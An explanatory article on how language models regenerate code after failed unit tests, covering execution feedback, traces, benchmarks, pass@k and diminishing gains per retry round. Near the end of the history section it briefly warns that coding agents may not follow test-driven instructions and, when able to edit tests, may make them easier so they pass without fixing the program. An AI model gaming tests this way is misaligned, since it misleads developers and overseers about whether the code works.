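# Running tests and regenerating code: how test results improve programs written by language models, and where the gains stop

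## How the loop of generating, testing and regenerating works

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues a text piece by piece. Because the training text includes source code, the model can turn a description in ordinary English into a working computer program. Its first attempt often contains a mistake, but a computer can run the program and compare its output with the expected output. In the loop, a script runs the program on a set of small checks. If any check fails, the script sends the program and a record of the failure back to the model, which writes the program again.

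Researchers call this loop self-repair or self-debugging. The small checks are unit tests, each of which calls a function with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. In Python, a unit test is often a single `assert` statement, which does nothing if the comparison holds and stops the run with an error if it does not. Execution feedback is the information the model gets from running the program. It can be a pass or fail verdict, an error message, or the values the program computed along the way.

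### The loop, step by step

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran about the simplest version there is:

1. The task text goes into the model, which writes a program. This first attempt is round 0.
2. A script extracts the code from the model's answer, adds the unit tests and runs everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a faulty program away from the rest of the machine.
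3. If every test passes, the loop stops and the task counts as solved in that round.
4. Otherwise the script captures the error message and builds a new prompt from the task text, the failed program and the message.
5. The model writes a new program. This is a retry round, and steps 2 to 4 apply again until a program passes or the loop reaches its cap, which Arimbur set at four retry rounds, or five attempts in all.

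If $p$ is the task, $M$ the model, and $c_{i-1}$ and $e_{i-1}$ the last program and its error, the next program is $c_i = M(p, c_{i-1}, e_{i-1})$. The model stays the same throughout, so a failure can improve the next program only through the text of the prompt.

Versions of the loop differ in how much of the earlier attempts they keep in the prompt. Arimbur's prompt contains only the latest failed program, while Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, kept all the earlier programs and messages. Extracting the code from the model's reply can also affect the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 73.2% in round 0 on a set of easy exercises, and Arimbur attributes this partly to reasoning text that the model mixed in with its code, which sometimes interfered with the extraction script. Some repairs may therefore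 have corrected the format of the reply and not the program's logic.

The program runs in a sandbox because nobody has read it beforehand. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the sandbox they built for OpenAI's early code model Codex. It uses gVisor, which emulates the host computer's resources for the program inside it, and firewall rules that block unneeded network connections.

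### A worked example

One exercise in the Codex paper asks for the sum of the odd numbers that stand at even positions in a list. The original task text includes three worked examples, and even so a single program from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had only a 0.17 chance of passing. Suppose a model receives the task without the examples and writes this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)
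```

The slice `lst[1::2]` picks out the second element, the fourth, and so on. That is how people count positions, but Python counts from zero. The script now runs one test, which expects 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. The function looks at 8 and 1, keeps the odd one and returns 1. The run ends with a message:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "check.py", line 4, in <module>
    assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
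AssertionError
```

This is an assertion failure, meaning the program ran to the end and returned a wrong value. If the model had misspelt `lst` in the second line, the program would have crashed there with a `NameError` that included the unknown name. A crash usually shows where the fault is and what kind it is, while an assertion failure shows only that the answer is wrong for some input. In Arimbur's experiments, assertion failures were the most common kind of failure at round 0 for all seven models.

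The message above contains the input and the expected value, because Python reprints the failing line. It does not contain the 1 that the function returned, though some set-ups add that too. The second prompt puts the pieces together:

```
Task: write solution(lst), which adds up the odd numbers
at even positions in a list.

This program failed a test:
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)

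Error:
    assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
AssertionError

Write a corrected version of the function.
```

The failing line settles what the task text left open. Only 5 and 7 add up to 12, and they stand at positions zero and two. The repair takes one character:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[0::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

The function now returns 12, the test passes, and the loop stops at round 1.

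The loop would also have stopped for a worse program, such as `return sum(lst[::2])`, which adds up every number at an even position, whether or not the number is odd. That program also returns 12, and it returns the correct answer, 9, for the second example in the original task, a list of five threes. Only the third example, the list 30, 13, 24, 321, exposes the error, because the function returns 54 instead of 0.

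### Visible, hidden and ground-truth tests

The loop runs visible tests and returns their failures to the model. Hidden tests are used only to grade the final program. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models, and its own tests, called ground-truth tests, define what counts as a correct answer.

Experiments differ in which tests they use in the loop and which they keep hidden, so their scores do not all measure the same thing. Zheng and colleagues ran only a problem's public tests in the loop and kept its private tests for the last program of each run. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did something similar with its prompting method, Self-Debug, on short Python tasks that each had one visible test and two hidden ones. Arimbur ran the benchmark's tests inside the loop and graded on the same tests. In that set-up,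 the last program in the example above would count as a success if the third test were missing, and no later step could correct the mistake. Such scores measure how well a model passes tests it can partly see.

Seeing a test helps a model even without feedback from running it. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models 148 hard programming tasks, first with the description alone and then with all the tests printed in the prompt, but never with failure messages. With one program per task, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks from the description alone, and between 37.2% and 54.7% when the prompt included the tests. The higher range includes runs in which the prompt forbade the model to use the tests. So when a retry succeeds, part of the gain may come from the text of the test, which the model could have had from the start,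 and only the rest from information about how its program failed.

Ground-truth tests also pass some wrong programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) took 50 problems from each of several benchmarks that a small model of theirs had solved according to the tests, and read one passing program per problem. On HumanEval, the benchmark of the Codex paper, 30% of these programs were wrong. On APPS, a large collection of contest and practice problems, 60% were. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), who introduced APPS in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, had put its false positive rate below 1%. They divided the wrong passes by all the problems that their model had failed to solve properly, most of which it never came near passing, whereas the 60% is a share of passing programs. Their model passed 12 problems that had only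 two tests, and 8 of those passes were false. Someone who wants to use the program needs to know the share of passes that are wrong.

The AlphaCode figure for APPS comes from generating 10,000 programs per problem. With that many attempts, an incorrect program is likely to pass a small set of tests. A loop makes far fewer attempts, but each retry gives an incorrect program another chance to pass.

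### Pass rates and equal budgets

Loops are usually scored by their cumulative pass rate, the share of tasks solved by the end of a given round. If a loop solves 60 of 100 tasks in round 0 and 15 more in round 1, the rate rises from 60% to 75%. It can never fall, since solved tasks leave the loop.

Arimbur set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to zero so that each task would give the same result every time, but results still varied slightly. In three runs with identical first prompts, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B solved 81.1%, 82.9% and 84.1% of HumanEval at round 0. Gaps of two or three points between methods on a benchmark of that size therefore deserve little weight.

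With some randomness left in, the model writes a different program each time, and it makes sense to ask for several. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent programs is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues, in the Codex paper, generated $n$ programs per task (200 in their case), counted the $c$ correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

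before averaging over tasks. The fraction is the probability that a random handful of $k$ programs out of the $n$ contains only wrong ones, and one minus that is the probability that it contains a correct one. There is a more tempting formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which treats the observed success rate $c/n$ as if it were the true one. It gives too low a value on average. The chance of $k$ failures in a row is a convex function of the success rate, so errors in the estimated rate do not cancel out. With 2 correct programs out of 10 and $k=5$, the tempting formula gives 0.67 and the unbiased one 0.78. With 200 programs and a small $k$ the difference nearly vanishes.

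Pass@k also shows how much a model gains from repeated attempts alone. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per task. With 100 programs per task, and the tests to pick out one that worked, it solved 70.2%. This is fresh sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone and never receives a failure message.

A loop with four retry rounds gets five attempts, so comparing it with a single attempt proves very little. In the exercise with the odd numbers, each program has a 0.17 chance of being correct, so the probability that at least one of five fresh programs is correct is $1 - 0.83^5$, or about 0.61. A loop that solved the exercise half the time within five attempts would succeed about three times as often as a single attempt, but less often than five fresh programs.

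An equal-budget comparison gives the loop and the baseline the same number of generations or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for). In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) count every program that the loop produces, so they compare ten first attempts with one retry each to a baseline of pass@20. Counting programs is a rough measure because retry prompts are longer, containing the failed program and the failure message as well as the task. Loops also stop when they succeed, so they seldom reach their maximum number of attempts, and a fair baseline should stop early too.

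A programming contest with hidden tests lets competitors write as many programs as time allows but penalizes each wrong submission. Li and colleagues modelled this with n@k, the share of problems solved when a system generates $k$ programs and submits only $n$ of them, chosen without using the hidden tests. Zheng and colleagues used n@k to show that the best number of retry rounds depends on the measure. When they ran Llama 3.1 70B on contest problems with ten runs of the loop per problem, pass@10 kept rising as they allowed more rounds, because each round added generations that pass@10 does not count. When they fixed the total at 100 generations and ten submissions, the best results came from at most three attempts per run, or two retry rounds.

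### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

"Multi-turn code generation" has two meanings in the literature. In the one used by Zheng and colleagues, each turn is an attempt. The user asks once, and if the program fails, an automatic message prompts the model for another.

Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) use "multi-turn" to mean a conversation in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*. In each task of their benchmark, MT-Sec, a user makes three requests in sequence. In one task, the user first asks for a function that runs a system command without arguments, then one that accepts a single argument, then one that accepts any number. In other tasks, the user changes their mind halfway or asks the model to reorganise code that already works. The tests run once, after the third request, and Rawal and colleagues state explicitly that they do not regard these turns as feedback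 loops.

In a retry round, the model works toward the same goal with new evidence about its mistake, while in a conversation, each new request adds a requirement and the model must still meet the earlier ones. A system can do both by retrying several times within each request. It is clearest to call a regeneration after a failed test a "retry round" and a new request from the user a "turn".

### The benchmarks that recur

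Seven benchmarks come up again and again in experiments on the loop.

- HumanEval, from the Codex paper, has 164 Python functions to complete, with 7.7 tests each on average. Its creators wrote the problems by hand, because the public code on which models train already contains solutions to many existing exercises.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) comes from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. It has 974 Python tasks for beginners, each with three `assert` tests and a reference solution, typically about five lines long. The original prompt prints all three tests, so none is hidden unless an experimenter hides it.
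- APPS has 10,000 problems from programming websites, at introductory, interview and competition level, with 131,777 tests in total.
- CodeContests, which Li and colleagues assembled for AlphaCode, draws on programming competitions. Its 165 test problems come with about two example tests each, nine hidden ones, and nearly 200 more that the team generated by altering existing inputs. The extra tests, together with the removal of poorly tested problems, cut the share of false passes from 62% to 4%.
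- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, started with 511 contest problems and about 17 tests for each. Every problem carries its publication date, so that an experimenter can use only problems newer than a model's training data. One of its standard exercises is a single retry after a failure.
- BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks with 5.6 tests each on average. It is about using existing software libraries correctly: 139 of them, 2.8 per task, according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026). The 148 hard tasks that Ben Sghaier and colleagues used are a subset of it.
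- SecCodePLT, which its own paper, *SeCodePLT* (2024), spells with one c fewer, has about 5,900 samples in Python, C/C++ and Java, covering 44 types of security flaw. It has functional tests, which check that the code does its job, and security tests, which check that an attacker cannot abuse it. Rawal and colleagues could use only about 60% of its secure-coding tasks, because the others look for flaws with fixed rules and do not run an attack.

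HumanEval and MBPP are easy by current standards, as Arimbur concedes. Many of the best-known results on retrying come from these two benchmarks, and those results are a weak guide to how retrying works on long or unfamiliar programs.

### Where the loop came from

Automated program repair is older than large language models. It dealt mostly with bugs in code that people had written, and researchers later applied it to machine-generated code. In 2021, Austin and colleagues tried an early version with a large language model, with people supplying the feedback as short typed hints about what was wrong. Over four turns of dialogue, the share of tasks solved rose from 30% to 65%. A year later, AlphaCode used tests to select programs, without repairing any. It generated enormous numbers of programs, discarded the roughly 99% that failed the example tests, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

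The current loop dates from 2023, when Self-Debug and similar methods showed that a well-written prompt could get an ordinary model to revise its own failed code without further training. The same year, Olausson and colleagues questioned whether the gains were worth the extra generations.

In the experiments above, a script outside the model decides when to run the tests and when to give up. As of 2026, coding agents, which are models with access to files and a command line, can run the tests themselves, read the output, edit the code and choose when to stop. Some of them load "skills", reusable files of instructions. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, describe skills that instruct an agent to write a failing test first, make a small edit, rerun the tests and check whether the edit broke anything. They warn that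 giving an agent these instructions does not prove that it followed them. If an agent can edit the tests, they may pass because it made them easier rather than because it fixed the program.

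## What a failed test tells the model

Researchers differ widely in how much information about a failed run they put in the next prompt. For example, the odd-numbers function from the previous section returned 1 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, where the test expected 12. The next prompt could describe that failure in several ways, listed here from least to most detailed.

| Feedback | What the next prompt could contain |
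|---|---|
| Verdict | The code is wrong. Please fix it. |
| Test output | The call returned 1, but the test expected 12. |
| Explanation written by the model | The function takes the second element, the fourth and so on, and adds up the odd ones. |
| Trace of the run | The slice contains 8 and 1. Only the 1 passes the check for odd numbers. |

The verdict, the test output and the trace are evidence from running the program. The model writes the explanation after reading the code but without seeing what happened inside the run, so a detailed explanation can still be wrong.

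### How far a bare verdict goes

In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied only the feedback on a fixed set of faulty programs. They took 572 tasks, each with one faulty program, from HumanEval, CoderEval (functions from larger projects) and SWE-bench Verified (real GitHub bugs). Some faults came from fixed rules, such as swapping an operator, and a model planted others. Some programs were a model's own failed answers. Five models then had one chance to repair each program.

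Every prompt contained the faulty program and a description of what it should do. When the prompt added only a sentence saying that the code was wrong, the models repaired 53.1% of the programs on average. When it added the failing tests and their expected results, they repaired 57.9%, so the test output raised the repair rate by about five percentage points.

Two kinds of feedback that look more informative did worse than the bare sentence. Warnings from a tool that checks code without running it led to 49.2%, and a review by GPT-4o-mini, which had not seen the correct solution, led to 48.8%. When the same reviewer could see the solution, the figure rose to 62.9%, so the models could follow written advice when it was right. These results probably overstate how well repair works in general, because the faults were planted in otherwise correct programs, while a model's own failed program may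 be wrong from the first line.

### Self-Debug and the model's own explanations

The idea that a model might debug its code by explaining it goes back to Self-Debug, a 2023 prompting method by Chen and colleagues. Programmers do the same in rubber duck debugging, where they explain code line by line to a rubber duck and often find the mistake along the way. Self-Debug's prompts included a few worked examples of such debugging, which the model imitated.

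Chen and colleagues compared a bare verdict, the test output, the test output with an explanation, and the test output with a trace. The model, not an interpreter, produced the trace by working through the program line by line on a sample input. They tested four models on MBPP and two other benchmarks, TransCoder and Spider. TransCoder asks for Python translations of 560 C++ functions, with ten tests each. Spider asks for SQL database queries and provides no tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4 and a later version of Codex solved on the two benchmarks with tests.

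| Benchmark and model | No debugging | Verdict | Test output | With explanation | With model-written trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |

In three of the four rows, the verdict accounts for most of the gain. One reason is that the task text already included the visible tests, so a model that learned its program was wrong could look up the expected values itself. The explanation then added at most 1.6 points. The model-written trace lowered Codex's score on TransCoder by almost four points.

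Running the tests helped much more than having the models discuss their code. When Chen and colleagues turned execution off and let the model judge its own programs, GPT-4's best gain on TransCoder shrank from 13.1 points to 1.1, and Codex's from 12.1 to 3.5. They attributed this to overconfidence, at least for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to approve their own first attempts. Gains were also small on Spider, where the model always has to judge its own programs. A verdict alone did not improve Codex's score. Explanations raised it from 81.3% to 84.1%, but none of the other three models gained much more than a point.

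### Checking recorded values block by block

*Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) replaced the imagined trace with a real one. Its method, LDB (Large Language Model Debugger), imitates a programmer using breakpoints, the places where a debugger pauses a program so that someone can inspect its variables.

LDB runs the failed program on a visible test and splits the run into basic blocks, stretches of code with one way in and one way out, such as the body of a loop. It records the variables before and after each block. The model then receives the whole sequence in one prompt, judges whether each block is correct, and explains why. Given these judgments in another prompt, it writes a new program. If a loop makes the run too long for the prompt, LDB includes only a sample of the blocks.

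One HumanEval task asks whether a list is in ascending order and allows each number to appear at most twice. GPT-3.5 had written a check that rejected any repeated number, `lst.count(x) > 1`. With the LDB prompt, it labeled the first five blocks correct and the sixth faulty, then changed the condition to `lst.count(x) > 2`. The corrected program passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

With GPT-3.5, LDB raised HumanEval from 73.8% to 82.9%, TransCoder from 82.3% to 87.7% and MBPP from 67.6% to 76.0%. Self-Debug, which does not use recorded values, achieved most of that gain from the same first programs, reaching 81.1%, 86.1% and 74.4%. Zhong and colleagues rebuilt Self-Debug because its code was not public. LDB scored higher than Self-Debug in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and the largest gap amounts to three HumanEval tasks.

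Zhong and colleagues also tried recording the variables after every line and after every function call, but recording them after every block gave the best accuracy for the fewest tokens. They suspect that a single line means too little by itself for the model to judge it.

### Why a wrong answer is hard to locate

Recorded values ought to help most when a program finishes normally but returns the wrong result. *From Guessing to Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Commons Compress, a Java library. A method has to skip a given number of bytes in a stream. It calls `skip()` in a loop, subtracts the number of bytes skipped from the number remaining, and leaves the loop if `skip()` returns 0. The test's failure message gives an expected value of 10 and an actual value of 0. Working from the code and this message, a model changed the subtraction, which had never run.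 The recorded values showed that `skip()` returned 0 on the first pass and the loop ended there, so the fix was to read the remaining bytes when `skip()` returns 0.

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) explains the difficulty with an older account of how faults become visible. The program must execute the faulty line, the line must put a wrong value into the program's variables, and the wrong value must reach the output. A crash usually happens at the second stage, close to the fault, because the interpreter can detect an illegal operation whatever the program is meant to do. An assertion failure appears only after the last stage, and its message points to the line in the test that made the comparison, wherever the fault is. Arimbur's repair rates fit this account, at about 77% for undefined names, which crash the program, and about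 45% for assertion failures.

Adnan and Kuhn then put the difference into numbers. Suppose that exactly one line of the program is faulty and call it $L$. Before any feedback, $L$ could be any of $n$ lines. The entropy $H(L)$ measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If every line is equally suspect, $H(L) = \log_2 n$, which is five bits for a program of 32 lines. Feedback $o$ reduces the uncertainty by the mutual information

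$$I(L;o) = H(L) - H(L \mid o)$$

where $H(L \mid o)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average once the reader has $o$.

A single run yields feedback at three levels of detail. The trace $\tau$ is the sequence of program states, that is, the values of all variables at each step. The returned value $y$ is the end of that sequence. The verdict $b$ is 1 if $y$ equals the expected value and 0 if it does not. Since $y$ follows from $\tau$, and $b$ follows from $y$, and since no calculation can add information about $L$ that its input lacked,

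$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau).$$

The verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. In the 32-line program, that leaves at least four bits of uncertainty on average about which line is wrong, equivalent to 16 equally suspect lines. The returned value can carry more information, and the trace can carry more still, because many different runs return the same value.

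A test that reports only pass or fail gives the model at most one bit of information on average, and often much less. Suppose there are 1,000 possible edits, each equally likely to be the only one that repairs the program. Finding it takes about 10 bits. Testing one edit gives an expected 0.011 bits, because the edit will almost certainly fail, and a failure gives only about 0.0014. With so little feedback, the loop depends almost entirely on how good the model's guesses already are.

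The inequality limits what feedback could contribute. It does not show that a model can use a trace, as Adnan and Kuhn acknowledge. A model may extract only part of the information in a trace, and a long trace can draw its attention away from the one value that matters. The formal argument also omits that the prompt already contains the program and, for a visible test, the input, which together fix every value in the trace for most programs. A reader who could execute code flawlessly would learn nothing from the trace, so it can help a model only by sparing it a calculation that it does badly.

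Adnan and Kuhn estimate that a model that predicts each step of a run correctly 98% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake in about 36% of cases. Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, measured how often GPT-4 could reproduce a program's full trace exactly. It did so for half of a small set of correct student programs, 26% of the failing ones, and 15% of a more varied collection. Training improves these predictions. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate a debugger, and it predicted the next program state correctly more than 90% of the time for the main debugger commands. On CruxEval, a test of predicting what Python functions return, it scored 83.2%, so it still got about one answer in six wrong, while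 running the function would have given the correct one.

### Mixed results with recorded traces

If models simulate code poorly, handing them the real values should help. In practice the results have gone both ways.

Haque and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs from three collections: student exercises, contest submissions and a Java version of HumanEval with planted bugs. One prompt contained a failing test, and another contained the same test plus a recorded trace. The trace clearly helped in two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. On the contest submissions, it raised GPT-4's share of correct repairs from 52.9% to 55.8%, but on the student programs the share fell from 79.1% to 73.7%. Trace length was part of the problem. Some traces had more than 10,000 entries, and in two of the three collections the failed repairs had longer traces than the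 successful ones. Results were steadier when a model first condensed the trace.

*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie et al., 2025) compared four trace formats with plain execution results on easy LiveCodeBench problems, using seven models and two strategies. In one strategy, the model wrote eight programs and then debugged them for up to four rounds. In the other, it wrote 16 programs, and a model acting as judge chose among them using the execution results. Traces brought no improvement in 36 of the 56 comparisons. The best format recorded only the variables that had changed, and it matched or beat the plain results in 11 of 14 comparisons. The count of 36 overstates the evidence against traces, because it includes ties and some models already solved every problem without a trace. The scores for single attempts are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests a set of only 26 problems, where one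 problem would move a score by almost four points.

The strongest evidence that traces help comes from *TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its system inserts print statements into the failed program, then uses one prompt to analyse the output and another to make the repair. It also keeps a record of failed repairs and goes back to the best earlier version when an attempt makes things worse. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system solved 89.0% of BigCodeBench. Without the print statements it solved 78.5%, a drop far larger than any gain LDB achieved over Self-Debug. With only the raw test failures, it solved 75.1%. The full system's lead over Self-Debug on this benchmark depended heavily on the model, and was 11 points with Gemini, 6 with DeepSeek-V3 and 1 with Qwen-Plus.

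These comparisons are only between kinds of feedback, so they don't show whether the model would have done as well by starting again in each extra round.

### Breakpoint Debugging against fresh sampling

Adnan and Kuhn designed their experiment around that question. They ran four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on HumanEval, BigCodeBench and 175 problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model had a first attempt and up to five retries. Before each retry, it received a cleaned-up error message that included the expected and actual values wherever the test was visible. Assertion failures accounted for 79% of the problems left unsolved on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all of them on HumanEval.

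They then took only the tasks that had ended in an assertion failure and gave each model six more generations on them. In one arm the model wrote six fresh programs from the task description. In the other it restarted the loop with a new first attempt and up to five retry rounds, this time with a method they call Breakpoint Debugging. If a program fails a visible assertion, a tracer runs it again and writes the values of its variables into the code as comments. Crashes still return the ordinary error message. The format resembles the one in *NExT* (2024), a method that trains a model to reason over such comments, but Breakpoint Debugging needs no training. For the odd-numbers exercise, written as a loop, the annotated program would look roughly like this:

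```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0                        # total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(lst), 2):  # i = 1, 3
        if lst[i] % 2 == 1:          # true at i = 3
            total += lst[i]          # total = 1
    return total                     # returns 1
```

The comment on the loop line is the useful one, because it shows that the function never read positions 0 and 2, which hold the 5 and the 7. To keep the comments short, the tracer prints only the first four and last two values of a long sequence, and it limits the whole trace to 6,000 characters.

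On BigCodeBench, the four models together had left 1,014 assertion failures, counting a task once for each model that failed it. Retrying with one trace at a time repaired 299 of them, and fresh sampling repaired 227. The trace did better for every model size. The paper gives the trace's repair rate as 26.7% in the abstract and conclusion but 29.5% in the results table. The table is almost certainly right. Its four rows add up to 299 repairs, which is 29.5% of 1,014, and 299 extra solutions over four runs of 1,140 tasks raise overall accuracy from 71.9% to the reported 78.4%. A 26.7% repair rate would raise it only to about 77.8%. Fresh sampling's rate is 22.4% in both places, so the trace repaired more by either figure.

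Not all of the 299 are due to the trace, because the new loop's first attempt is a fresh sample, made before there is any failure to trace. That attempt solved 9.5% of the leftover tasks. The trace-guided rounds therefore added about 20 percentage points, compared with about 13 for the other five fresh programs. Over the whole benchmark, the two methods end at 78.4% and 76.8%. Adnan and Kuhn ran each configuration once, so the chance variation in that gap is unknown.

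The gap widened with model size. Fresh sampling repaired 26% of the smallest model's remaining failures but only 16% of the largest model's, while showing the model the trace repaired between 27% and 33% at every size. A strong model that has failed a task six times tends to write much the same wrong program again, and the trace gives it new information.

The models' behaviour changed more clearly than their scores did. On BigCodeBench, 28% of retries with ordinary error messages returned exactly the program that had just failed, compared with 8% of retries with a trace. The share of retries that passed more tests than the previous attempt rose from 13% to 17%, and the share that passed fewer stayed at 7%.

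### A trace cannot mend a misread task

On HumanEval, using the trace repaired 21 of 40 tasks and fresh sampling repaired 20. On LiveCodeBench, using the trace repaired 22 of 449 leftover tasks and fresh sampling repaired 29. The LiveCodeBench difference is small enough to be chance, but the trace brought no advantage.

This is partly because LiveCodeBench hides some of its tests. More than a quarter of the remaining programs passed every public test and failed only a hidden one. In those cases the feedback showed only that a hidden test had failed, so the model had no input to trace.

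Hidden tests cannot be the whole explanation, because the trace barely helped with the public tests either. The share of leftover programs that passed the public tests was 27.8% with ordinary error messages and 28.5% with a trace, and about half of the programs that passed in the trace condition did so on the new first attempt, before any trace existed. Adnan and Kuhn think that programs for contest problems often fail because the model's plan was wrong, even though the code carries it out correctly.

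A small example shows why a trace is useless there. Suppose a program must pay an amount with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and the model writes one that always takes the largest coin that fits. For an amount of 6 it takes a 4 and two 1s, when two 3s would do. The trace shows the remaining amount falling from 6 to 2, then to 1, then to 0. Every value is correct under the program's rule, and no single line is at fault. The program needs a different approach, but a prompt built around the old program can lead the model to keep the old one. The information argument doesn't apply here because it depends on there being one faulty line.

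The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because Adnan and Kuhn did not sort the failures by cause, which they leave to future work. Based on their results, they advise tracing visible assertion failures, but generating new programs instead when the tests are hidden or the task comes from a programming contest.

### What a trace costs

Every trace makes the prompt longer, so it pays for itself only if the loop finishes in fewer calls. If a format makes each call $\rho$ times as long, the total number of tokens falls only when the number of calls drops by more than

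$$1 - \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

Including one trace made each call 1.15 to 1.21 times as long, so the loop had to make 13% to 17% fewer calls to break even on tokens. On BigCodeBench it made 16% fewer calls and used 3.9% fewer tokens. On HumanEval it made 30% fewer calls and used 16% fewer tokens. On LiveCodeBench it made only 3% fewer calls and used almost 17% more tokens.

Adnan and Kuhn also tried including a trace for every failing test in the same prompt. Calls became 1.5 to 1.7 times as long, total tokens rose on all three benchmarks, and the models repaired fewer tasks than with one trace (261 against 299 on BigCodeBench). The models also mentioned the trace less often in their replies. These results agree with what Haque and colleagues found about long traces.

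The token savings are less impressive than they look, because the baseline is the original loop on tasks it had failed. That loop used all six calls on every one of these tasks, so any method that solved some of them early would need fewer calls. Fresh sampling has the same advantage, and its calls are also shorter.

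## How much each retry adds

Every loop needs a cap on its retries, and researchers usually pick one without testing it. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) criticises this habit because the cap affects both the cost and the final score. Choosing a cap sensibly requires knowing how much each round adds, and Arimbur published those figures for seven models. They were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Each model had up to five attempts at the 164 HumanEval tasks and at 257 tasks from a cleaned-up subset of MBPP.

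### Five attempts, round by round

All seven models improved on both benchmarks, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The table gives the cumulative pass rate, in percent, for the models with the smallest and largest gains on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 4.9 |
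| HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 17.1 |
| MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 16.0 |
| MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 30.0 |

The first two retry rounds produced between 76% and 95% of the total gain, depending on the model and the benchmark. On HumanEval, the fourth round added nothing for three of the seven models and one solved task for each of the other four.

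A model that starts with more failures can gain more percentage points while repairing a smaller share of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points on HumanEval and Flash only 9.8, but Pro eventually repaired 28 of its 44 failures (64%) and Flash 16 of its 22 (73%). Scout likewise gained more points than the conventional Llama 3.3 70B (14.0 against 10.4) only because it had more failures to repair. It repaired 57.5% of its failures, and the 70B model repaired 60.7%. Arimbur suggests that Scout's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, may help it repair errors, but these repair rates don't support that.

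### The share of remaining failures fixed

A late round can add little because few tasks are still unsolved, or because the model fixes few of those that are. Dividing the number of tasks newly solved in a round by the number unsolved when it began separates these two causes. The table below does this for HumanEval using Arimbur's counts, added up over the seven models, so a task counts once for each model that failed it. The last column does the same for MBPP using the rounded pass rates.

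| Retry round | Unsolved at the start (HumanEval) | Solved in the round | Share fixed | Share fixed (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% | 45% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% | 19% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% | 13% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% | 4% |

The shrinking number of unsolved tasks therefore explains only part of the decline. If the models had kept fixing 34% of the remaining failures in each round, they would have solved about 51 HumanEval tasks in round 2 instead of 21, and about 43 failures would have remained after round 4 instead of 110.

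Combining the models' results exaggerates the decline a little, because Llama 3.1 8B, which repaired the fewest of its failures, made up a growing share of the remaining tasks. It accounted for 54 of the 229 tasks at the start of round 1 and 39 of the 114 at the start of round 4. But its own repair rate also fell. It fixed 10 of 54 tasks in round 1, then 4 of 44, 1 of 40 and 1 of 39. The late rounds had very few repairs, so the difference between 12% and 4% is much less certain than the drop after round 1.

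### Which failures a retry fixes

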